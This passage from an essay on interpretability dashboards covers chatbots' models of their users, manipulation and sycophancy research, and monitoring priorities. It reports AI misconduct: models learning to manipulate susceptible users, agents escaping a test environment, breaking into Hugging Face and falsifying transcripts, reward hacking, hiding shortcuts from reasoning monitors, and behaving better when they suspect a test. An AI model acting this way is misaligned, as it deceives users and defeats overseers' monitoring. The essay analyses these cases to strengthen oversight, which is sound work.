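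A reader of the summary on Slashdot objected that a human could make the same deductions. That is true of a single conversation, but a shop assistant who guesses a customer's income doesn't usually write the guess down or combine it with years of other conversations, and the customer can see who is guessing.

The proposal's greater weakness is that it doesn't define a belief. A company could comply by showing only its stored profile of the user, not the chatbot's model of them. It could also show readings from a probe that describes users correctly but misreports what the chatbot assumes. A stricter rule would require companies to disclose any inference that demonstrably changes the answers. Outsiders could check for such inferences by varying who the user appears to be.

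Zittrain also suggests that users' "proxies" could examine how models treat different people. Auditors could do this with invented users and publish their findings, for instance that a chatbot gives women shorter answers, without labelling any real person. This would avoid most of the privacy problems of a dashboard, but a particular woman still wouldn't learn what the chatbot had assumed about her.

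### Designs that protect privacy

Designers can reduce the risks of a display in several ways, but each leaves some of them in place:

| Design | Prevents a lasting label | Hides the guess from someone looking at the screen | Lets users reject a guess without revealing the truth | Keeps the guess from affecting replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never store the readings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Compute them on the user's device | On the company's side | No | No | No |
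| Leave sensitive attributes off by default | For those attributes | For those attributes | Not needed while off | No |
| Let users choose "unknown" | No | Yes, once chosen | Yes | Only if the steering works |

Never storing the readings is the simplest design, but users have to trust the company not to keep them. It also doesn't protect the conversation itself, so someone could still infer the same things from it later.

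With local computation, the company would never produce a label. It could send the activations to the user's device, where software would apply the probe. For the Pro version of DeepSeek-V4, one layer's activations at the last token of a message are 7,168 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 14 kilobytes, less than a small photograph. Companies might refuse because activations could help competitors study their models. A user who wanted to correct a reading would also still have to send the correction to the company's computers to steer the chatbot.

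A small model on the user's own device could also analyse the conversation, much as Monteiro and colleagues' software analysed exported chat histories. It would show what somebody could infer from the text, which would help the user decide what to share, but it couldn't show what the commercial chatbot had assumed.

Anthropic's default for sensitive memories is a reasonable starting point for a dashboard, since people who want a health reading could turn it on. However, users who see no health reading might think the chatbot has made no guess about their health. The settings should therefore distinguish between hiding a reading, not computing it, and preventing the attribute from influencing the answer. The last is much harder, and neither of the first two achieves it.

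An "unknown" setting would let people reject a chatbot's guess about them without telling it the truth. Neplenbroek and colleagues' attempts to steer models towards "no information" had mixed results, so designers would need to test the setting before offering it. They could set an attribute to "unknown" for pairs of users who differ only in that attribute, then check whether someone reading the replies could still tell them apart. If only people with something to hide chose "unknown", the choice itself could reveal that they were hiding something, which is a good reason to make it the default for everyone.

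## How a model of the user can serve manipulation

In his Atlantic article, Zittrain describes a car dealership's AI sales assistant that chats with a buyer about which car would suit him. In a passage Weaver quotes, Zittrain writes that by the end the assistant may have a good idea of "how much money the buyer is ready to spend". It could then stop mentioning cheaper cars without the buyer ever learning why.

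A chatbot can use what it infers about someone to help them or to manipulate them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between rational persuasion, which relies on sound arguments, and manipulation, which misrepresents facts or exploits people's biases. For example, an assistant might infer that a car buyer has three children and help him by suggesting a bigger car. It would be manipulating him if it inferred that he worries about breakdowns, then exaggerated the risk to sell him a warranty.

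A dealer's chatbot can manipulate buyers without the dealer planning it, because training that rewards users' approval can teach a chatbot to exploit the people who are easiest to please. A dashboard meant to protect buyers could also be used to persuade them to buy.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

The largest test so far is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models and rated their opinions on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, the conversations moved opinions by 8.34 points on average. Personal information added 0.43 points, and no more than 1 point in any version of the test. That information included people's initial opinions and their reasons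 for them, and sometimes nine demographic and political details.

Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. On this evidence, a chatbot that produces many doubtful claims is a greater risk to voters than one that knows their age.

A smaller experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), seemed to show a much larger benefit. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it.

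But in that comparison, both the debater and the information differ. When GPT-4 had the information, the odds were 48.7 per cent higher than when it didn't, with an uncertainty range from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher. The original paper reported the difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, an *Author Correction* changed the p-value to 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that the information helped.

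Wachowiak and colleagues studied decisions instead of opinions, asking 120 participants to choose a job candidate, an investment, a business strategy and how much file access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four tasks, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Knowing the participant's personality and experience made no significant difference to its success. The estimates ranged from 19 percentage points worse to 20 points better depending on the task, so the study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

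Demographic details may be the wrong information to use for persuasion. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes Teeny and Matz's argument that tailoring a message to someone's age or gender shouldn't work unless that attribute matters to the person. They expect personality and moral values to be more useful. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matching political advertisements to people's personalities had a small, consistent effect. The researchers estimated that it would persuade about 2,490 more people per 100,000, which could decide a close election.

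*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, but appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. This is a problem for dashboards that let users correct a chatbot's model of them, because a user who fixes a mistake could also make the next sales pitch more effective.

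Selling may offer more scope for tailoring than political argument. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 per cent chose one, compared with 61.2 per cent of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. The chatbots tailored their descriptions to the reader much more often for sponsored books than for others, and conversations with more of this tailoring were more likely to end with the person choosing a sponsored book. But disparaging the other books was more strongly associated with that outcome, and the researchers did not vary these tactics separately.

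A chatbot may also have information about users that they never typed. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Their opinions moved towards the chatbot's in 53 per cent of conversations with these signals and 26 per cent of those without. However, when the chatbot received the signals, it also had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, so the instructions may explain some of the difference.

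None of these experiments followed a user's relationship with a chatbot over time. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations, or a summary of a survey about the user, did not make people feel closer to it or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a final test. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), though this result was exploratory. The number of personal details they disclosed also grew faster over the five days. Nobody had told the chatbots to manipulate anyone, so the study can't show what a dealer could do with the same memory.

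These experiments measure how much extra information about the user adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness, not how persuasive it would be without a user model. A chatbot that isn't given a profile still forms a user model from the conversation, so the chatbots in the comparison groups had one too. To measure the effect of the user model, researchers would have to suppress the directions in the chatbot's activations that represent the user and see whether it became less persuasive.

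### What training on approval can teach

A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to earn approval from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training, or using a second model to filter the training examples, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

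Some simple arithmetic explains why this behaviour depends on telling users apart. Suppose that 2 users in 100 reward manipulation with one point, the other 98 deduct a point for it, and honest answers score zero. The scores would be:

| What the chatbot does | Points from the 2 susceptible users | Points from the other 98 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulates nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manipulates everybody | 2 | −98 | −96 |
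| Manipulates only the susceptible users | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Manipulates the susceptible users and 3 others by mistake | 2 | −3 | −1 |

Honesty scores best if the network can't recognise susceptible users, but if it can recognise them well, manipulating only those users scores best. Anything in its activations that separates these users from the rest is enough, even if it doesn't represent gullibility as such.

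Targeting also makes manipulation hard to detect in testing. If testers resemble the general population, a group of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of including no susceptible users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The 2024 experiment used simulated users, and real ones give less consistent feedback. But the experiment shows that manipulation can appear without anyone intending it.

*Language Models Model Us* makes a related argument about deliberate deception. A con artist who wants to keep a victim's trust for months must avoid saying anything the victim would find unbelievable, and so needs to know what the victim believes. Any AI system that tried to deceive someone for a long time would need the same knowledge. Knowing the person's age and gender would help it less than knowing how trusting they are, which is harder for researchers to measure.

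Sycophancy is a milder and much more common result of training on approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so broadly.

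A chatbot can flatter without a user model, by calling every question excellent or repeating an opinion the user has just stated. To agree with an opinion the user hasn't stated, it has to infer what she thinks. In 2025 Shomik Jain and colleagues tested this with two weeks of conversations from each of 38 people. Access to the earlier conversations made models reflect a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it from those conversations. A stored summary of the user produced the largest increases in general agreeableness.

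More recent work suggests that such agreement affects people's lives outside the chat. Akbulut and colleagues cite 2026 research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that several models gave more sycophantic personal advice than people did. In follow-up experiments, sycophantic advice made people intend to act less considerately towards the other person in a conflict. Someone who has quarrelled with her sister may feel better after the chat and be less likely to apologise.

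A dashboard could expose some of this manipulation. If it indicated that the chatbot had classed a user as someone who needs reassurance, she might discount the chatbot's praise. But the users this training teaches a chatbot to target are the most likely to welcome what it tells them, and they may be the least likely to check the dashboard.

### When the display does the persuading

Suppose the car dealer adds a dashboard. It shows that the assistant has inferred that the buyer has a family of five and prefers electric cars, and that the assistant's honesty reading is high, but it omits the assistant's estimate of his budget. Even if every reading shown were accurate, the buyer would still have a misleading picture of how the assistant was treating him.

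Viégas and Wattenberg proposed letting developers display internal data "as they see fit". A careful developer could use that freedom to design a good display, but the dealer could use it to leave out the budget or choose a scale that makes a score look lower. A raw flattery score of 0.4 fills 40 per cent of a dial that ends at 1, but only 20 per cent of one that ends at 2.

A display may increase users' trust even if it does nothing else. In the MIT experiment, people who saw a trait chart reported more trust in chatbots that were no better. Chatbots can also use a disclosure to sell. When Salvi and colleagues added "Sponsored" labels to their bookshop, the chatbots occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of the book's quality.

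Social media companies have offered explanations of this limited kind for years. In *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021) criticise Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button because it gives only superficial information and users have to ask for it. They call this "nominal transparency" and contrast it with transparency that demonstrably helps people understand what a platform does with their data and act on that knowledge. A chatbot's dashboard should have to meet the same standard.

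Users can also mislead themselves with controls that change the chatbot's model of them. Wattenberg, quoted by Weaver, said that the system behind TalkTuner could give "diametrically opposed answers depending solely on who the user is". TalkTuner had no control for politics, but other researchers have since extracted a chatbot's estimate of a user's political orientation. A user who could fix that estimate at "conservative" might get conservative answers to every political question and take the consistency as a sign that the answers were correct.

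The same control could do the opposite if a curious user switched it to "liberal", asked again and saw how much the chatbot had tailored its first answer to her. Which effect is more common probably depends on the default, since few people will keep switching after the first day. Designers could also restrict what a pin affects. A user's age should change the exercise advice she gets, but her politics shouldn't change what the chatbot says about whether a tax cut raised revenue. Designers could let the chatbot use a political pin to choose examples or explain unfamiliar terms, as long as tests showed that its factual claims stayed the same.

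A readout could also help someone who is trying to get harmful output, though Viégas and Wattenberg's speedometer reply applies here too.

### Can people resist what they can see?

Supporters of dashboards can reply that a buyer who sees his estimated budget will understand why the chatbot hasn't suggested a cheaper car, and can ask for one. Some evidence suggests that people recognise targeting better when they know what it targets. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues showed women ten advertisements for beauty products, half designed for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which were aimed at people like them. Women who had just seen their own extraversion score were right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who had seen an unrelated score. A general description of extraversion did not help.

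This is encouraging because an extraversion score is much like a reading from a user model. But the study measured whether people recognised the targeting, not whether they resisted it.

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested more directly whether a warning helps people resist targeted messages. In three studies with 1,767 people, they showed political advertisements that either matched or did not match each person's openness to new experience. Before some of the matching advertisements, a pop-up warned people that the advertisement seemed to be written to appeal to them. People rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Each study was large enough that it would very probably have detected a 5 per cent reduction. However, the studies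 relied on people's own ratings of persuasiveness and did not measure changes in their votes or beliefs.

Disclosure has done little better with chatbots. In the bookshop experiment, 55.5 per cent of people chose a promoted book when they were told in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and those books were labelled, compared with 61.2 per cent without disclosure. The difference was not significant. Wei and colleagues told participants about the body sensors halfway through the session. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but there was no clear sign that their opinions moved less. Because the disclosure always came at the same point in the session, even the lower ratings could have another cause. One participant knew about the sensors but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

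These results don't settle the matter for dashboards. People learned from the warnings that someone was targeting or promoting something, but not what the system had assumed about them or what it had left out. Following a recommendation also isn't always a mistake. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were probably no worse than the rest, and most people who had chosen to keep their book rather than take a dollar still kept it after learning about the experiment.

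More specific warnings can work when one choice is clearly worse. Wachowiak and colleagues had a second language model read the conversation and privately warn the user when it detected manipulation. The manipulative chatbot's success rate fell from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent. The warnings also made people somewhat too cautious, and honest chatbots' success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. The second model needed only the text of the conversation, not access to activations.

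The car buyer might benefit from a warning such as "This assistant estimates your budget at £30,000 and has not mentioned 12 cheaper cars." I expect the note about cheaper cars to change more decisions than the budget estimate, and software could produce that note by comparing the conversation with the dealer's stock list. A trial could show some buyers only the estimate, some only the note and some both. If adding the estimate made no difference, the case for showing the user model as a defence against manipulation would be much weaker, though people might still want to see it for other reasons.

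### Who would have to check the display

The buyer can't check the dashboard himself, beyond noticing whether it describes his family correctly, and the dealer has a reason to make it flattering. The company that built the language model could digitally sign the readings so that the dealer couldn't alter them. But that company might depend on the dealer's business, and a signature wouldn't reveal which readings the dealer had hidden.

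An independent auditor would therefore have to do it, probably with a regulator's power to demand access. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits of both the instructions that companies give their shopping chatbots and how the chatbots behave. For a dashboard, the auditor would need to establish four things:

- The readings come from the model that customers actually use, and they predict how it treats them.
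- The display includes every inference that substantially affects what customers are offered.
- The operator's instructions don't tell the chatbot to use an inference against the customer.
- Switching off an inference stops it from affecting the replies.

Wei and colleagues argue that turning off the body sensors should remove both the data and the instructions to adapt to it. They also propose logging which signals the model received and when, and which instructions were active. The dealer could keep a similar log of inferences, and an auditor could compare it with what buyers saw.

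As a further check, the auditor could pose as buyers with different apparent budgets, even if the company refused to share its activations. The auditor would have to repeat the whole audit after each significant update, since a new version of the model could treat buyers differently while the old probe's readings stayed reassuringly the same.

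## Whether interpretability should serve users, debugging or safety first

An auditor who saw a sales chatbot's estimate of a car buyer's budget could report the dealer to a regulator, while the buyer could use it to ask about cheaper cars or go somewhere else. AI companies already read their models' activations to find the causes of faults and signs of dangerous behaviour, which is closer to the auditor's use. Displays for lay users are still mostly research prototypes.

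| | Debugging | Safety | Lay users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the result | The chatbot's developers | Auditors before release, monitoring staff and software afterwards | The person in the conversation |
| What they can do | Correct the training data or retrain the model | Delay a release, stop an agent, investigate | Rephrase, correct an assumption, check elsewhere |
| How accurate it must be | Good enough to suggest a cause, which they then test | Very few false alarms across millions of runs | Right often enough for someone who can't test it |
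| What an error costs | Wasted work, or a fault that stays in the product | A missed attack, or more alarms than anyone can read | Misplaced trust or needless doubt |

### One sycophancy probe, three kinds of reader

Suppose a company has a probe that flags 80 per cent of flattering replies and mistakenly flags 10 per cent of other replies. All figures in this example are invented.

The developers want to know whether an update has made the chatbot more sycophantic. If the update doubles the share of flattering replies from 5 to 10 per cent, the share that the probe flags rises from

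0.05×0.8 + 0.95×0.1 = 13.5 per cent

to

0.10×0.8 + 0.90×0.1 = 17 per cent

With 10,000 replies from each version, chance would almost never produce a gap this large. More than half of the flags are wrong in both versions, but the developers only need the change in the total. They have to check that the probe's errors haven't changed, because a rise in false alarms from 10 to 14 per cent would look much the same. They can do this by reading a sample of the flagged replies. They could then look for the cause, as OpenAI did after it withdrew its flattering update in 2025.

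A user of the older version sees a warning light instead of a total. In 1,000 replies, the light comes on 135 times, and only 40 of those replies flatter her. When it stays off, the chance of flattery falls from 5 to about 1 per cent, which is useful to know. She can also respond to a warning easily by asking again without revealing her opinion. But she has no practical way to find out that 70 per cent of the warnings are false, and after a week she may start to ignore them.

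The safety team watches agents that write and test software. Here sycophancy could mean an agent telling the person in charge that a program is safe because that is the answer they want. If this happens in one run in 10,000, then in a million runs the probe flags 80 of the 100 bad ones and 99,990 harmless ones, which is too many for anyone to investigate. A slower second check that kept 90 per cent of the real alarms and 1 per cent of the false ones would leave 72 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. People could investigate those, but they would still miss 28 of the 100 bad runs.

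A mediocre probe can therefore be good enough for debugging but far from good enough for users, and for rare failures it can only be a first filter. Real probes may be worse than this hypothetical one. In the MIT tests, messages designed to bring out sycophancy hardly changed the sycophancy score.

### The laboratories' priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey lists monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise, but not a display for customers.

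One reason for the change is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has reported a similar decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra. A second reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking", and they may not be able to learn this from its own account.

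According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activations into text is working better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, although the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool behind the investigation of Claude's unexpected Russian replies to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool's descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They also found that AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing that model's training data.

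A probe measures only what its designers thought to look for. A description can include something nobody expected, but it can also include something that isn't there. An auditor can check a suspicious description by another method, as Anthropic's team did. A lay user would find a sentence easier to read than a dial, but would probably also believe it more readily.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, and that they now work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They judge progress by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for the real goal.

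They had learned this from their own work on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many simpler features. The team spent much of 2024 on these, partly on improving technical scores that turned out to be hard to interpret. They learned more from a practical test. They had predicted that probes built on the simpler features would work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly did not.

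Their main example of useful work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well in all 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but in more than 80 of them its output expressed suspicion of a test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that when researchers steered the model away from the directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, it mentioned tests less often and sometimes misbehaved. The misbehaviour rate was between 0 and 5 per cent in most settings, but reached 8 or 9 per cent with some directions. Steering in random directions neither reduced mentions of tests nor caused misbehaviour.

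Nanda and colleagues describe the model as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass the test. Henry reports a milder interpretation from Anthropic, that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Either way, the unsteered test had made the model look better than it was. This kind of result helps someone deciding whether to release a model, but a user who learned that her chatbot suspected a test could do very little about it.

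One reader of DeepMind's post about its change of direction objected that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and imagined Newton having to justify mechanics by its effects within ten years. The objection also applies to dashboards, which depend on basic findings about what networks represent. If the large laboratories study only what helps them within 18 months, universities will have to do more of that basic research, mostly on smaller models.

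The tools that researchers have built so far also favour experts. In their November 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues classify eleven interfaces by purpose:

| Interfaces | Purpose | For lay users? |
|---|---|---|
| TalkTuner | Control, auditing | Yes |
| The two MIT trait displays | Decision support | Yes |
| Assistant Axis, Goodfire Ember | Control, auditing | No |
| GAN Dissect, GAN Paint (image generators) | Control; GAN Dissect also for understanding the network | No |
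| Circuit Tracer | Understanding the network | No |
| ConceptViz, SAE Semantic Explorer, Concept Explorer | Exploring concepts | No |

The table lists only some existing interfaces, so the share built for lay users, three in eleven, isn't a reliable estimate of the field's priorities. At least one of the survey's four authors also worked on each of those three, which suggests that few groups are building them. Huang and colleagues call auditors and safety researchers the main beneficiaries of existing tools, but only two of the eight expert interfaces in the table have auditing as a purpose. The table is better evidence that researchers build for other researchers than that they put safety first.

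### The case for safety first

A dashboard helps only if someone is looking at it, and the most serious failures may happen when nobody is. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on the test. No customer was chatting with these agents or could have shut them down.

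Henry writes that the incident was hard to investigate. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. But the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found that they had succeeded in small ways in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's report or in OpenAI's.

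Activations would have been useful evidence because an agent can't alter them by editing a transcript. Still, the incident is a better argument for monitoring in general than for interpretability. OpenAI said that its current monitor, which reads written reasoning and was not running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has since built probes for reward hacking, which means gaming the scoring instead of doing the task. It reports a clear internal signal that the probes can detect in real time. TalkTuner uses the same kind of probe, but a company could connect Goodfire's probes to an automatic shutdown instead of waiting for someone to read a display.

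The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, makes the general case for monitoring AI agents. Agents may work in critical infrastructure or financial services, where a mistake or an unauthorised action can do great harm. Monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or a human review. The institute also warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that researchers understand their limits poorly, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

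Safety teams can work with imperfect readings because they don't have to rely on just one. Henry quotes Nanda's argument that interpretability adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated" from the other defences. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 20 per cent of attacks and a probe misses 50 per cent. If their failures are independent, together they miss only 10 per cent. But the probe adds nothing if it catches only attacks that the monitor already catches. A lay user who sees only one warning light has no second source of evidence to check it against.

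This is a strong argument for assigning a laboratory's limited staff to safety first, but a weaker one against dashboards, because most of what users would want to see has little to do with a break-in at Hugging Face.

### The case for users

Viégas has argued that interpretability can make networks safer only if both experts and lay users have access to it. One reason to think so is that experts mainly find what they look for. A TalkTuner participant discovered by chance that the chatbot offered poorer travellers shorter holidays. A safety team looking for dangers such as deception and cyberattacks would have had no reason to check for this.

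Users can also check the chatbot's model of them against what they know about themselves. To find out that its chatbot had assumed the wrong age, a company would have to collect the user's real age, which would create another privacy problem.

What a user notices won't help anyone else unless it reaches the developers. A dashboard could include a button for reporting an odd reading, which would send the conversation only if the user agreed. Developers could then test the suspected bias on many invented users. The display for users could therefore help developers find bugs, even if most reports turned out to be wrong.

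Viégas and Wattenberg also expected dashboards to help a society set limits for AI systems. They have a point, since people who have never seen a reading would struggle to say how much flattery they would accept. But a display of one conversation can't show how often a chatbot flatters people in general. The public would need figures from auditors for that.

Some experts also want AI companies to reveal more about their systems. Henry reports a November 2026 lecture by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Christiano said the evidence needed to forecast the next few months of AI is "closely held proprietary information", so the public depends on a few outside researchers who review it. Giving every customer a dashboard wouldn't change this, but publishing summaries of what safety monitors detect would help more.

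People who use AI systems to make decisions about others fall between customers and safety researchers. Huang and colleagues imagine a tool for someone who reviews job applications with an AI system's help. If the system wrote that a candidate showed little leadership potential, the reviewer could compare two CVs that were identical except for the university. The tool would show where the system's activations differed, and the reviewer could swap the relevant concept between them to see whether the assessment changed. A recruiter could do this without understanding neural networks, and has more time and responsibility than someone asking for a recipe, so tools for such professionals may be a more realistic next step than a dashboard for everyone.

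### Shared tools, separate work

Serving users, debugging and safety use much of the same basic technology. The tool that revealed Claude's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested can also reveal what Claude has inferred about a user. A developer can use a vector for sycophancy to compare two versions of a model, to warn users or to alert a monitor.

Researchers also share tools publicly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers, and have released the code and an online demonstration. The demonstration is on Neuronpedia (2026), a public interpretability platform, which announced it in October alongside an interface project with the MIT Media Lab. Safety researchers and interface researchers therefore already use some of the same infrastructure.

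Supporters of these different priorities also work together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring and auditing among the field's applications, and its co-authors include Wattenberg as well as Lindsey and Nanda.

Once a team can read the model's internal representations, monitors and dashboards require different work. A monitor needs tests on rare and deliberately concealed misbehaviour, while a dashboard needs plain labels, privacy controls, trials with hundreds of people and checks in many languages. Time spent on one does little to advance the other, so a small team has to choose between them.

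Probes and the translation tool also differ in how much computation they need. Applying a probe to one layer of DeepSeek-V4 Pro takes 7,168 multiplications, which is negligible compared with producing a token. The translation tool's descriptions come from a language model that started as a copy of the chatbot, so producing them for every message would take a lot of computation. A company could more easily use it for an audit or a suspicious run than for every conversation. Everyday dashboards will probably have to use probes, with translation as an occasional extra.

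Priorities can differ between organizations. A company whose agents can break into other companies' systems should put its best researchers on monitoring first, because no one outside the company can do that work. University laboratories can instead run trials with lay users on open-weight models. Once a company has tested a reading for its own purposes, showing it to users is a smaller step, though some readings should stay private.

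### Who can supply the readings

Outsiders can't compute readings for a closed model because they don't have its activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's public demonstration uses Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and the trained translation tools that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released are also for open models. Anyone can use these releases to learn Anthropic's methods, but only Anthropic can apply them to Claude.

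Access can be a problem even inside a company. METR couldn't query the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Open-weight models can also be hard to study. Kimi K3, which Henry mentions, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes a great deal of computing power to examine.

As a partial solution, Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same text and reading its internal representations instead. For safety, this might be enough to detect that a conversation concerns a cyberattack. It is much less suitable for a dashboard meant to show the chatbot's model of the user. If the smaller model represents the user as a teenager and the commercial chatbot represents her as an adult, the dashboard will be wrong.

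So the readings have to come from the operator, which has reasons to withhold them. One is legitimate, because if users could see the reading that a company's misuse monitor relies on, an attacker could keep rewording a request until the reading fell. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or control over training.

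Companies could show users some interpretability readings and keep secret the ones that guard against attacks, while giving independent auditors access to those. They could show a flattery reading, because an attacker gains little by getting a chatbot to flatter without detection. The same is mostly true of readings of a story's genre or of how much expertise the chatbot assumes the user has. An estimate of the user's intent is a harder case, because both attackers and users whose intent was misjudged would want to see it.

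### Training pressure on a public reading

If customers and journalists could see a sycophancy reading, companies would want it to be low. They could lower it by making their chatbots flatter people less, or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detected the flattery.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related accident, in which a training run mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who read only the reasoning would have greatly overestimated the model's improvement.

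This is an analogy, not evidence about dashboards. Written reasoning consists of tokens the model generates, and the penalty applied to them directly, whereas a dashboard reading comes from activations, and displaying it doesn't train the model. The problem would arise only if a company used the reading in training or to choose which version to release.

Training could then lower the probe's reading without reducing flattery. Suppose a chatbot's flattery depends on the sum of two activations, which are 3 and 1, and the probe reads only the first. Training that penalises the reading might change them to 0 and 4. The reading would fall from 3 to 0, but the sum would still be 4, so the chatbot would flatter as much as before. Training might instead reduce both activations, as intended, but the display would look the same.

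Choosing between versions by their readings can mislead a company even without such training. Suppose it makes 20 versions that flatter people equally, and their readings differ only by random error. If it releases the version with the lowest reading, that reading will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too low. The company may honestly believe it has chosen the least sycophantic chatbot.

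This puts debugging in conflict with the display. A developer who finds a direction for sycophancy will want to use it to remove the fault. That may work, but the direction is then a poor way to check whether the fault has gone. Google says it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and a company with a public dashboard would need a similar rule for the readings it displays. It could instead train the chatbot on people's judgements of its replies. After each update, raters who can't see the readings could check whether a low reading still means less flattery.
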